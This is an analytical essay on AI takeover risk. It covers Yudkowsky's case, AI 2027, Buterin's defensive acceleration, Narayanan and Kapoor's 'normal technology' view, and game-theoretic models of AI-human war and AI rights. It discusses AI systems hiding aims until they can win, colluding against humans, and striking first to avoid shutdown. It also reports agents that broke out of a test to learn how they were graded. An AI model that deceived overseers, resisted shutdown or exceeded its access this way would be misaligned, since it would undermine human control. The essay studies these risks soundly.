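An agent that understands its situation can choose what its overseers see, including how capable it appears. Yudkowsky expects a hostile superintelligence to hide its aims until it is nearly certain to win once it acts openly. He also doubts that laboratory tests could reveal what it would do, because it won't have a real opportunity to overpower its creators until it is capable of doing so. Developers could train the AI to behave well in a toy version of that situation, but he expects the training to produce a patch that fails once the AI is much smarter.

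If the agent hides successfully, its overseers have nothing to react to. But an agent that expects its developer to replace it soon may make its attempt early, when it is likely to fail, and so give people some warning.

A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* who is sympathetic to the book accepts that this could happen, but thinks it helps less than one might hope, because an AI that can take over with 95% confidence is still in a very different situation from any AI that people have studied. That seems right about the AI's behaviour, but a failed attempt could also persuade governments to stop deploying such systems, which they could do without understanding the next AI.

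### No second try

Engineers usually learn a lot from failure. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that most of the danger comes from people being unable to learn this way from a sufficiently capable AI, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. He returns to the subject in a more recent post, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence).

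One of the post's two space examples is the Viking 1 lander on Mars. NASA's engineers knew that nobody could visit the lander to repair it, so they built it to accept software updates by radio, which let them fix many faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, so they couldn't correct the mistake and never regained contact.

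NASA also lost the Mars Observer, which it launched in 1992 and lost contact with three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapour had leaked and collected in its pipes during eleven months in space, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, good physics and test chambers on Earth, but none of the tests had reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky thinks the change from a harmless AI to one that could kill everyone will be far bigger than the change from a test chamber to space. He compares testing the harmless AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. Even if the person is no smarter when you lend them the billion, they know it is a much better time to steal.

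One commenter replied that many of Yudkowsky's critics already accept that there will be a first critical try. They disagree with him about how much of what people learn from weaker AI will still apply, and how much safety work weaker AIs could do. These are questions of degree that stories about space probes don't settle. *A non-review* also points out that plenty of reactors and spacecraft have worked, and expresses doubt that there is a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. Another commenter answered that a gradual approach doesn't remove the problem, since people still have to apply lessons from failures they survived to a situation where failure would kill them.

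Most of this concerns whether developers can give an AI the right goals. If the goals are wrong, having no second try means that people can learn only from the AI's failed attempts to win. It doesn't make any particular attempt more likely to succeed.

Yudkowsky's other example, the Maginot Line, is closer to this case. France began building these fortifications in 1929 and left a gap at the Ardennes forest, because its commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through. Germany came through the Ardennes in 1940, and France fell without a chance to extend the line. France later recovered, but only because Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were still fighting. After an AI takeover, there might be nobody left outside the AI's control to help.

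### Slow and divided overseers

Ngo asked Yudkowsky how governments would respond to AGI. Yudkowsky's best single guess was that they wouldn't, at least before it had killed anyone. He thought it more likely than not that a government like America's or Britain's would prepare no better than governments had for the 2007 mortgage crisis. If governments did act, he expected them to do the wrong thing in some unpredictable way, as American regulators did when they stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests. The best response he could imagine was something like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war, and he doubted that present governments could manage even that.

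Ngo objected that Yudkowsky was drawing only pessimistic lessons from the pandemic. Many countries had also imposed lockdowns of unprecedented severity, which suggests that governments will sometimes accept enormous disruption to limit a danger. Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't foreseen the lockdowns. But governments imposed them after people had started dying, so they are weak evidence about how governments would treat an AI that had done nothing visibly wrong.

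Yudkowsky also thinks that good oversight of the leading company would only delay the danger. He expects that two years after one developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because the chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. He therefore thinks someone would have to carry out what he calls a pivotal act, using a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His standard example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI, though he says he doesn't want anyone to do this. He also doesn't expect a superintelligence to protect people from its rivals, since he thinks the superintelligences would find it easier to make deals with each other.

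### Which claims carry the argument

The conclusion depends much more on two claims than on the others, although Yudkowsky asked readers of the 2021 conversations not to describe any of his points as the main one, because what he emphasises depends on what the other person doubts. The first claim is that AI passes the human range quickly, which would make the capability gap enormous. The second is that a far more capable agent's plans are unforeseeable, which would make defensive stability irrelevant at a gap of that size. If both are true, the agent's chance of success is close to 100%.

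If those two claims are wrong and the chance per attempt is only 5%, it would take fourteen independent attempts to make a win more likely than not. Hidden aims and weak oversight would still be very bad, because they would allow more attempts, but they wouldn't be enough on their own to show that a win is nearly certain.

The evidence for the two claims is mostly theoretical. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for relying on vague theory, parables and analogies. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which has some abilities that the most powerful existing models lacked. According to notes by AI in Context, which retold the story in a video, Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words. That would make its plans much harder for a human monitor to read.

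Ngo made a related complaint in 2021. Yudkowsky's pessimism rested on a general theory of how minds pursue goals, and Ngo asked what it had correctly predicted in advance. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, so anyone who forecasts what AGI will do has to reason from those two or rely on some other theory without saying so. This is a reasonable defence of forecasting from poor evidence, but it is less convincing as a defence of his confidence. When Ngo asked about the chance that some unexpected development would save humanity, Yudkowsky put it below 10%.

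### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of this kind, in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 its AI is a better programmer than any human, and by September it has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human speed, so each copy does roughly a year of work every week.

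Agent-4's goals differ from those OpenBrain intended, and it plans to design a successor that will serve its own goals. Researchers find evidence of this, and in October someone leaks it to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that a Chinese rival is only a few months behind.

The story has two endings. In one, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the trust of the American government by being extremely useful. The United States and China each let their AI systems build huge numbers of robots, because each fears falling behind. The two countries' AIs then secretly make a deal while appearing to negotiate peace. In 2030, when they no longer need people, they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows down and shuts off Agent-4, and humans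 stay in charge.

*AI 2027* is a useful test of the argument because a story has to specify who does what. Agent-4 isn't very good at hiding, and people catch it early enough to stop it. In the ending where the AIs win, governments give them most of their factories and robots. The result therefore depends heavily on oversight, even though *AI 2027* forecasts that the capability gap will grow extremely fast. The story also assumes that robots can multiply quickly. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said he expected superintelligent AI to pour resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that attackers in the story improve enormously while the world's defences hardly change.

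In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the predictions for 2025 in its scenario, AI 2027, with what had happened. It estimated that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. At that pace, the scenario's events of September 2027 would happen around the end of 2028. A delay of a little over a year would give defenders and regulators more time, but it is almost no evidence about who would win once an AI like Agent-4 existed.

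### Whether intelligence brings that much power

Grace doubts that being smarter than people is enough to overpower them. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. Bob's advantage comes from what millions of people discovered, built and organised. So we should compare an AI somewhat smarter than the smartest human with a very able person, and we shouldn't expect it to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

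She also finds little sign that smarter people end up in power. By her figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, an advantage far too small to give them control of the world. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for trustworthiness also help people gain power, and an AI might have none of these. The companies selling its work would keep the proceeds.

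Grace's argument largely allows for the obvious reply that developers can copy an AI. If the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think fifty times as fast as a person, they do as much thinking as 15 million people, or 150 times as many as worked on the Manhattan Project. Grace says that achievements on the scale of a society need something on that scale, and she thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing recorded knowledge.

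But the calculation leaves out that thinking faster doesn't make a factory enrich uranium faster. It also leaves out that, as Grace herself notes, the copies can't spend all their time on a takeover if their developer expects them to do other work. The outcome depends on how much of the AI systems' thinking serves their own goals, and how much of that goes into gaining power.

Her other main objection is that people will have AI tools too, which could keep the capability gap small. For example, an AI agent that makes pictures would be far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using the image generators of late 2022.

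Yudkowsky would probably reply that such tools wouldn't stay tools. He argues that nobody can train an AI to be very good at driving red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common. Similarly, he expects an AI good enough at inventing powerful technology to have most of the skills it would need to take over. He makes a partial exception for mathematics, where he thinks a system might prove theorems far beyond human ability without pursuing goals in the outside world. Grace agrees that equivalent tools might not exist if training can't avoid producing agents.

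Even if the tools did exist, people would be slower than agents to use them. Grace thinks this hardly matters for large, slow tasks such as scientific research, where reaching for a tool takes a tiny fraction of the time, but she expects agents to have a substantial advantage in fast-changing strategic situations. A sudden attempt to seize control would be such a situation, so her objection is more convincing about the years before an attempt than about the attempt itself.

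Grace and Yudkowsky are also talking about different sizes of capability gap. Grace uses "superhuman AI" to mean systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She thinks AI systems with slightly more combined capability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. She therefore nearly agrees with Yudkowsky about a large enough gap. Overall, she thought in 2022 that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone would conclude that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely.

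A lot therefore depends on how long AI spends between those two levels. *The Problem*, another statement of MIRI's case, describes superintelligence arriving in a world much like today's. A commenter responded that if AIs about as good as people at programming, AI research and computer security exist for several years first, a superintelligence would also have to defeat a world that had been using them all that time.

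## The view that a well-defended world can hold

A few years with capable AI would make a later superintelligence's task harder only if people spent those years strengthening the world's defences. Buterin wrote about what they should build in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agrees with enthusiasts like Andreessen that technology has made life enormously better, but he thinks AI is unusually dangerous and that people should choose which technologies to speed up. He would give priority to those that help people protect themselves, an approach he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

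Buterin takes the danger seriously. In a 2024 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%, slightly below his estimate a year earlier.

### What defensive acceleration would build

Buterin's clearest example is disease. Suppose someone releases a plague that kills 45% of the people it infects, spreads from each of them to 18 others, and takes a long time to cause symptoms. Today it would reach every major city before anyone reacted. In the world he wants, laboratories would already be checking sewage for unfamiliar germs, and volunteers would be searching social media for clusters of people who felt ill. Filters and ultraviolet lamps would clean the air in every building, and manufacturers could produce a new vaccine quickly. He thought many of these measures could be taken without coercion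 and for perhaps $5 billion of government money at most, and he complained that governments weren't taking them.

Against larger physical threats, he mostly wants people to be able to survive on their own. He says most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, so villages with their own electricity, food and satellite internet would be much safer. He is wary of developing weapons, even for defence, because the side that seems to deserve them today may not deserve them in five years.

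Attacks can also come through information. Any reasonable person would recognise some of these attacks, such as hacking and fraud, but people disagree about what counts as misinformation. Buterin's favourite tool for the disputed cases is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. It favours corrections that people from across the political spectrum find helpful, so no authority has to decide what is true.

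He avoids central authorities because he also fears that an organisation powerful enough to control AI everywhere would become an inescapable tyranny. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses a similar aim under the name "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

Some kinds of attack may be easier than defence whatever people build. Buterin thinks strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Cannons made castles useless, but he finds it unclear whether warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. One listener objected that nuclear weapons plainly favour the attacker, and that good computer security does not protect people from germs.

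Which of them is right depends on what the agent needs to do. Suppose it has a 90% chance of succeeding with a biological attack, a 50% chance of disabling its opponents' computers, and a 20% chance of defeating their armed forces, all independent. If it needs all three, its overall chance is 9%, because the strong armed forces make up for the weak medical defences. If any one is enough, its chance is 96%. An agent whose only goal was to kill as many people as possible might need just one. An agent whose goal is to run the world afterwards also needs power stations, chip factories and machines that obey it, so it probably has to succeed at several things.

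### Buterin's answer to AI 2027

In July 2025 Buterin applied these ideas to the AI 2027 scenario. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reprints his essay, and Kokotajlo answers it in the comments. Buterin expects superhuman AI to arrive later than in the scenario, and says his arguments become stronger the longer it takes. But he sets aside both the timing and whether superintelligence would be hostile, and concentrates on the ending in which the AIs kill almost everyone.

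Buterin's main objection is that the ending is inconsistent. Even in the bad version of the story, people can cure cancer and ageing by 2029 and upload their minds to computers. Yet in 2030 they seem no better protected against germs than they were in 2025. He thinks that if AI gives one side such powers, it should give the other side some of them too.

In the story, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread quietly until nearly everyone is infected, and then a chemical spray triggers them. Buterin lists defences that were already under development in 2025. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, quick testing and isolation by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to a factor of 18. He says that would stop even measles from spreading, and it would just about hold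 his imagined plague to one new infection per case.

This calculation assumes that nearly everyone has the defences. If half of all transmission happens in buildings without clean air, the first factor falls from 4 to 1.6, and each person with the plague infects 2.5 others. Buterin replies that installation would be quick in the world of the story. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put lamps, filters and sensors in buildings. Some of those sensors would sequence unfamiliar viruses and could detect a bioweapon before it made anyone ill.

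He doesn't think such defences would make a biological war safe. They wouldn't stop mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. He argues only that the attack would probably fail at least in part, and that the risk of failure could deter an AI that already had a lot to lose. The attempt threshold supports his argument, because an AI that already gets most of what it wants from peace needs very good odds before it attacks.

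But this kind of deterrence may save people's lives without leaving them in charge. The AI might value peace so much because humans can no longer take anything from it, in which case it has already won.

An AI could also combine biological weapons with other attacks. Buterin says the defences would then work only under three conditions:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control all of them.
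- Consensus-1 can't hack everyone's defences and disable them at once.
- Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

He thinks the first is a political choice. Governments could buy all their security systems from one company, or they could combine local and open-source ones.

He is more optimistic about hacking than most experts are. He thinks a software developer with a good enough bug-finding AI could run it on each program before release and leave attackers nothing to find. Some bugs would remain in unimportant programs, and developers would still sometimes misunderstand what people wanted, but he doesn't think either problem would let an attacker into the systems that keep people alive. He wants similar checks on chips, and factories designed to make those checks possible. He accepts that in the short term, an attacker with the only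 superintelligent bug-finder would find a lot of bugs.

His evidence that software is becoming more secure is weak because it comes from a survey of bug rates that he had an AI produce. He has a better argument from the story, in which 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI each think 2,400 times as fast as a person. If they couldn't write secure code, he says, we should doubt that superintelligence would be as powerful as it is in the story.

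To resist persuasion, people would have AI that ran on their own devices and was loyal to them. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker already scans messages on a user's phone for scams and rumours. A superhumanly persuasive AI would then be arguing with a person helped by an AI only slightly weaker than itself. If there wasn't time to give everyone such an assistant, Buterin would start with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

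He concludes that a single dominant AI is dangerous even if its developers have tried hard to align it, because nobody could correct it if they had failed. He would still slow the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced chips with no exemption for armed forces. But he thinks his arguments make it riskier to oppose open models on principle, or to race to beat China. He wants people to put more effort into strengthening defences, which he calls armouring the sheep, and less into hunting down all the wolves.

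### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He thought a real conflict would be messier than the one in his story, that later AI would leave more time for defence, and that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare for any particular weapon. He also shared Buterin's worry about a single dominant AI.

But he doesn't think armour could provide most of the protection. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be practical. With superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned. It might be acceptable for weaker ones to be misaligned.

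His most important reply is that misaligned AIs would build the defences. He imagines the leading AI companies merging with their competitors or driving them out of business during 2028, by which time their AIs are already misaligned. Those AIs would produce nearly all the new technology, and could leave out or sabotage anything that might stop them later. So people could have a cure for cancer but no good defence against biological weapons. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made much the same objection.

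Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could advance, doubted the AIs could do this unnoticed. He said a company's staff could ask human experts for the fifty most promising defensive projects and compare the experts' list with the AI's. If the AI had missed a very good idea, that would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the staff could train it to stop. Kokotajlo compared the staff to the public today. He said most people don't want OpenAI to gain enormous unaccountable power, but they can't agree on whether its failure to pioneer better corporate governance is sinister.

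Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought a company had far more influence over its AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that things would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI. He had been imagining that the leaders trusted it and a few employees were worried, roughly as in his story. Whether the defences get built may therefore depend on how much the company's leaders trust an AI that has been very useful to them.

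Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of each other, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson thought six months was short compared with the years it would take to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover.

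How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. If AI's capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as a rival six months behind, but if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Buterin had similarly noted in his interview with 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, their relative strengths stay the same, but if growth itself speeds up, a small lead becomes a large one. His case is therefore much weaker in a fast takeoff like the one in AI 2027 than in a slow one.

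Even excellent defences might not keep people in control. Kokotajlo imagined a France whose power grid and computer networks could resist superintelligent hackers, but which would still have to defeat an army of robots made in the United States and China. He thought Buterin's three conditions might prevent a sudden and total victory for Consensus-1, but wouldn't stop it from winning the war.

Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read the essay, doubted more generally whether people would prepare in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

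Buterin's argument still seriously weakens the story, because a hostile superintelligence could produce that ending only if it also captured, deceived or sabotaged nearly everyone who could use AI for defence. Kokotajlo's account of how this could happen is plausible, but it needs further assumptions about mergers and about whom leaders would trust. His objection still holds too, because the defenders' AI has to be loyal as well as capable, and Buterin doesn't explain where it would come from if every leading company had failed at alignment. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, saying who builds the defences and when, and predicted that he would find it difficult.

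### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't expect defenders to face anything like Consensus-1. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but remained tools under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People could lose control if AI systems became more capable, used their capability to gain power, and then used that power against human interests. They say people who fear superintelligence concentrate on aligning AI systems because they have little hope of stopping capable ones from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate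 on stopping the systems from gaining it.

Like Grace, they attribute humanity's power mostly to its accumulated knowledge and tools, and they count AI among those tools. They therefore compare AI with people who are using AI. They expect AI alone to far outperform such people at only a few real-world tasks, mostly ones where speed matters. Controlling a nuclear reactor already requires faster responses than any person can make, so engineers automate the fast parts while staying in charge of the whole system.

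They also predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion wouldn't be very reassuring even if it were correct, because an agent could pay or deceive people instead.

Their other main argument is that AI spreads slowly. After someone invents a new method, companies have to turn it into products, and then organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but hospitals need the prediction before that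 happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations would stop a paperclip maximiser early, because they give a system important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

This is a good argument about an agent that misbehaves at the first opportunity, but a patient agent would pass every early test. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. They expect AI to make deception easier but also to help people detect it, and they point out that developers can examine a system's internals. How much that helps depends on how well anyone can understand what they find.

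"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. It compares the risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, before further measurements settled the matter. But further research can also show that a speculative risk is high.

Their argument also leaves out the circumstances Kokotajlo worries about most. They exclude military AI and reject a fast takeoff, so they don't ask what would happen if governments hurried to give AI systems control of robot armies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI won't necessarily continue to behave like earlier technologies.

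They recommend resilience, which is much the same as defensive stability. They give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, so it makes more sense to rely on spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. They would defend against engineered diseases by screening orders for dangerous materials. Defences like these work against both criminals and misaligned agents.

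Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting powerful AI to a few developers, because if everyone depends on the same model, one flaw affects them all, and if someone steals it, the rest of the world is unprepared. However, they admit that some of their own proposals, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. This is one reason it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027, a difficulty they discuss in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). In the slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track".

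### Their view in 2026

In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI to transform society over decades. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, he and Kapoor clarified that slow adoption does not make people safe from attack. An attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work, so the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how resilient society is.

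They were writing about human attackers, but the same is true of a hostile agent. Slow adoption limits how much power people give the agent, but it does much less to limit how much the agent can take by hacking once it has the tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor remain fairly hopeful about defence, but they don't expect an easy transition. For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding software bugs, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. But in the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites, and many schools, hospitals and power grids still have poor defences. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely available models are only a few months behind the best ones. If so, restricting the best models gives defenders a few months to prepare.

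In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a response to a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, while security specialists mostly saw a company neglecting basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor think both were partly right.

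They say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that nobody has solved the problem of controlling agents as they become more capable. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and call for better methods of control, usable tools, and standards that make companies adopt them. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capabilities if people make the necessary investments. Their optimism now depends on more than it did in 2025, when they said that deception was just an engineering problem.

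### What defenders would need

Buterin expects AI to become far more powerful than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but all three assume that defenders will have AI comparable to the attackers', will have it in time, and will use it. Kokotajlo mainly objects to the first two assumptions. He expects that any AI good enough to help will either be on the attackers' side or arrive several months too late.

The assumption that people will use the defences they have is also doubtful. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the Hugging Face attack, one of the world's leading AI companies failed to apply methods that would have stopped it. Governments have done little better. Buterin's cheap measures against disease had stalled by 2024, only a few years after a pandemic. In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that American policy on resilience had been underwhelming. Their explanation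 was that resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to work together, while a president can restrict AI companies with a single order. They expect that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience will eventually be forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and protect people less.

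## The view that the outcome turns on many competing agents

People with weak defences might still keep control if the agents would gain more from dealing with them than from fighting them. This is most likely if there are many agents of similar strength, so that none has a decisive strategic advantage and each has to worry about the others.

Those who expect many competing agents disagree about whether this would be good for people. Some hope that trade and law would keep the peace between people and AI systems, as they mostly do among people. Others think the agents could win without a war, either because people would gradually hand over everything that matters or because the agents would make deals with each other and leave people out.

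### The case for trade

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks the usual argument for AI takeover depends on AI jumping from almost powerless to almost godlike. If its abilities grow gradually, there may be a long period when agents have to compromise with people and with other AI systems. Trying to take over the world requires a lot of resources and might fail. An agent with valuable skills could instead sell its work, become far richer than any human, and leave the legal system in place.

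Barnett argues that if agents could easily defeat people, then people would be no threat to them, so agents would gain little safety by attacking. He compares such agents to Jeff Bezos, who has no need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his position.

He also expects agents to want their own property to be secure. Countries don't seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. An AI system will also become obsolete when better ones appear, so it has a reason to support rules that protect those who can no longer compete. People whose labour had lost its value could then live on pensions and the capital they already owned.

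This last argument works only if agents believe they would endanger their own property by robbing humans. People have often respected property rights only within their own group, as European settlers in North America did when they took land from the people who already lived there. The comparison with Bezos is also weak, because a minimum-wage worker owns very little that Bezos could want, while humanity starts out owning all the land, power stations and computers.

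Even if Barnett is right about peace, the agents might still win. He describes a future in which AI systems own 99.99% of the universe and humans own 0.01%, which would make people many times richer than they are now. He argues that anyone who calls this a catastrophe needs to explain why. If humans could never get any of the other 99.99% back, the agents would have won. One of his critics thought this outcome was probably about as bad as a violent takeover, because about 95% of what the critic cared about was how resources in space are used.

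### Why wars happen when both sides lose by them

A discussion between Barnett and Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, partly inspired *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher Simon Goldstein. Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. In this model, war destroys things, so two sides that know how a war would probably end should both prefer to divide what is in dispute rather than fight over it.

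Suppose two agents, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10. A's expected payoff from war is therefore 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, and B's is 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. The range is 20 wide because each side avoids a loss of 10 by not fighting.

The model predicts peace, but the weaker side may get little from it. If A would win with probability 0.95, A expects 85 from fighting and B expects −5. B would then rather surrender the whole prize than fight for it, so A could take everything without violence.

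Bargaining can also fail when one side's strength is hidden. Suppose B knows that A is either strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, and thinks the two are equally likely. A strong A will fight unless it gets at least 70, and a weak A will settle for 30. If B offers 70, A always accepts and B keeps 30. If B offers 30, a weak A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights and B can expect only 10. The low offer gives B 40 on average, so B makes it, and war follows half the time.

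A strong A can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would say the same thing. Proving its strength may weaken it. For example, if an agent showed people the software flaw it could use to shut down their power grid, they would fix the flaw.

Goldstein thinks hidden strength would be an unusually serious problem between people and AI, because nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence very differently. Some leaders may assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and so put their own chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to bargain.

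A rapid shift in power can cause war even if both sides have complete information. Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 100, and fighting would lose each side 10. A's chance of winning is 60% this year and will be 90% next year. Next year A will be able to expect 80 from fighting, so B can hope to keep at most 20. B can expect 30 from fighting now, so it attacks, although both sides would prefer a permanent deal in which B kept 40. A can promise that deal today, but nothing will make A keep the promise next year. If A's chance were going to rise only to 70%, B could still hope to keep 40 next year and might wait.

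If AI systems keep improving, humanity is in B's position, and an agent that expects people to shut it down for this reason may strike first. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large shifts in power: developers keep training AI with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may improve each other. Some obvious compromises would also shift power, because accepting an off-switch weakens an agent in every later negotiation, and letting an agent improve itself weakens people. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same model to countries and finds a significant risk that one would attack another to stop it from building superintelligence first.

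If war did break out, it might be hard to limit. Countries at war have sometimes spared each other's civilians or stopped at a river or coastline, because each side could see where the line was and had something similar to lose. Agents may have no civilians or cities of their own, and the data centres they run on may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests making the two sides' positions more alike, perhaps by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. He also proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and letting AI systems take part in democratic politics.

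Goldstein concludes that war is relatively likely, even though he uses a model that favours peace. He limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because much stronger ones would have as little reason to bargain with people as people have to bargain with ants.

### Contracts with AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein propose a way to make peace more attractive. They start from current law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. A developer that finds its system has the wrong goals can delete or retrain it, and the police and courts will back the developer. The system can expect to be deleted or retrained whatever it does, so threats of further punishment won't deter it. The payoffs below represent this situation, with the humans' payoff first and the AI's second. A human "attack" includes shutting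 the AI down or retraining it.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other attacks, attacking gets it 1,000 instead of 0, and if the other doesn't, 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

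To solve this problem, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and both sides gain from it. Over many years, these gains could be worth much more than anything either side could seize today. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so people could deter it with fines. A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. A right not to be switched off wouldn't solve it either, because the AI would expect people to withdraw the right when it became inconvenient.

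In Salib and Goldstein's model, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Each side prefers peace if it expects the other to be peaceful, but prefers to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by giving each side a reason to expect the other to cooperate.

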